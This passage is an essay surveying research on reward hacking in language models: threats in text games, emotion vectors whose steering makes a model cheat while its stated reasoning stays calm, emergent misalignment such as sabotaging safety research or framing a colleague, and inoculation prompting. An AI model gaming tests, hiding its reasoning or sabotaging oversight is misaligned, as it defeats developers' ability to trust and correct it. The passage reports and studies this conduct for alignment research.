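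Roth and colleagues found that threats had little effect on how often five models cheated in text games. The prompt told each model simply to win, that it would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that its existence depended on winning. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater pressure. But each model played only 30 games at each level of pressure, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If a model's true cheating rate were 20%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 7 percentage points.

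These results all concern the tone of a question or an instruction. Yeager and colleagues' high-expectations note worked on pupils who had just received criticism, so a closer test of models would add encouragement or a threat to a critique of a failed answer.

### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model for a response to pressure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern, or vector, for that emotion.

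The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, changing only the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed the vectors' activity.

In one coding task, the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's attempts kept failing, and less active once Claude found a shortcut that passed the tests. To see whether the vector affected the behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it. Across seven programming tasks with no legitimate solution, reward hacking rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, and hacking fell from about 65% to 10%.

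Something that resembles desperation can cause a model to cheat, and the model's text doesn't always show it. In one example, adding the "desperate" vector led the model to cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm.

The experiment doesn't show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim it does. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and the model probably acquired most of them by learning to predict human writing. They also seem to track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood.

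It also doesn't show that an unkind critique would have the same effect as steering, which can push a vector further than any ordinary remark would. Roth and colleagues' threats hardly changed how much models hacked, which suggests that threatening words may not activate the "desperate" vector very strongly. Repeated failure might activate it more. That could be one reason models in their games hacked more when the puzzles were harder, although rewards for shortcuts in training would also explain it.

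These findings complicate the claim that motivation plays no role in ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that runs tests during an attempt reads the failures. The resulting activations may affect whether it keeps trying or cheats, and training then rewards whichever it did.

### Permission to exploit the task

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that when models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks, they also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned them but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere.

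In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran. Nearly every attempt eventually used a hack. The model then behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. When the training prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model hacked just as much but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack.

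The technique is called inoculation prompting. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. However, Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit.

One explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English after they removed the instruction.

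When a model trains on a fixed answer, the push towards each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model use Spanish in general. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so it learns them.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this idea. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

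### How far the comparison with Butler holds

Butler thought grades did harm when pupils took them as judgments of their ability and rank. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the same exploit earned the same reward with and without permission, and only the description of what the exploit meant differed. This isolates the effect of meaning better than Butler's experiments did, because a grade and a comment differ in much more than meaning.

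Some control experiments support the comparison. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo instruction that resembled a successful one but didn't mention the faulty code, and it didn't stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones.

Other results suggest that the model is partly responding to the form of the instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the trained models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given that instruction, and rarely or never did without it. But they also did so fairly often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. A pupil who understood the first instruction would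 be unlikely to react to the second in the same way.

Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this, because the model trains on its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself, a prompt that meant the opposite of the original instruction no longer triggered misbehaviour. The original instruction still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers.

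A small change of wording can matter too. In one test by Wichers and colleagues, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" prevented a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Jose and Stastny's other experiment is the hardest to reconcile with Butler's account. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If the model's interpretation of the reward were what mattered, the documents should have reduced its misbehavior.

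This also fits poorly with the explanation based on surprise, because the documents had made hacking more familiar and the model learned to hack sooner. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and bad behaviour.

The better classroom comparison may be a teacher who allows copying for one exercise. Pupils may copy that day without deciding that copying is normal. Inoculation similarly ties a behaviour to a situation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models hacked almost every time with the training instruction present and almost never without it. The separation can be weaker. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports hacking rates of 23% to 45% after inoculation, depending on the test prompt. Without inoculation, the rate under one of those prompts was 49.8%.

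A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model with the original instruction, similar wording and the opposite instruction. Africa and Holmes found that typing the original instruction could bring back misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time. Replacing it with an invented token that users can't type lowered the rate to 8% or less, but they concluded that this hid the behaviour without removing it.

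### Learned patterns or something like motivation

These effects could all come from patterns in human writing. Characters in stories cut corners when they are desperate, so a model trained to predict stories may do the same when its own situation looks desperate. This would explain why the emotion vectors apply to any character, and why the effects of politeness vary with the language and the model.

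The evidence for something like motivation is the vectors' effect on behavior. Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's activations while it read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. The average gain was 212 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, enough to turn an even choice into roughly a 77% preference. Adding the "hostile" vector made the model less likely to choose the activity. A state that changes what a model chooses and whether it cheats functions partly as motivation, wherever it came from.

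The two views can both be right, since one is about where the states come from and the other is about what they do. But their predictions differ if "motivation" means a lasting state that affects how the model pursues its own task.

| Test | Learned pattern | Something like motivation |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to someone else, in an email the model reads | Could change the model's work about as much as a threat to the model | Should have much less effect |
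| An unrelated task after a harsh critique | Effect should mostly disappear | Effect should continue |
| A task for which human writing offers few examples of people under pressure | No consistent effect | More or less effort, as on other tasks |

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors have a short reach and that the model uses them for many characters. Both findings favour learned patterns on the first two tests. But they come from measuring activations, and the tests would need to measure the model's work, such as how many approaches it tries before giving up or cheating.

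To test whether tone affects training, a developer could make three versions of one set of critiques by adding a warm, neutral or threatening sentence to each critique and leaving the advice unchanged. The developer would then train a separate copy of the model on each version and compare the copies' first attempts at new problems. A difference would show that tone affects what a model learns. Before attributing that difference to motivation, the developer would also need to rule out that the added sentence had changed how the self-teacher interpreted the advice.
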